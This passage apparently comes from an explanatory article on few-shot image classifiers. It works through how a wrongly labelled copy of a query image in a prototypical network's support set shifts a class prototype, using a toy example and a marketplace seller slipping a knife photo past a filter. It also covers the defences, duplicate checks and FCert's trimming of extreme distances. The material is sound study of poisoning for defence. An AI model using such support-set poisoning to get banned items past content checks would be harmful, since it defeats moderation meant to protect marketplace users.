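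A prototypical network lacks this second effect, so the result of a wrongly labelled copy is easy to calculate. If one of a class's K support images is an exact copy of the query, the query's distance to that class's prototype is (K − 1)/K of its distance to the mean of the other examples. In the toy classifier, replacing B's example (0, 4) with a copy of the query at (1.5, 1) moves B's prototype to (0.75, 1.5). The squared distance to B falls from 6.25 to 0.81, below the 1.25 for A, so the classifier labels the query B.

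The formula contains no encoder weights, so the attack doesn't have to transfer, but it is weaker with more examples. With five images per class, the copy shortens the distance to the chosen class's prototype by a fifth. The marketplace seller's knife would therefore pass only if the mean of the other four examples in that class were less than 1.25 times as far away as the knife prototype. A classifier that uses the label of the nearest support image would always accept the knife.

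The seller would have to get the photograph into the support set under the wrong category, and a mislabelled knife is easy to spot among 25 images. Alparslan recommends checking for duplicates of the query before every prediction. FCert drops the smallest and largest distances in each class, so it would discard the copy even without that check.
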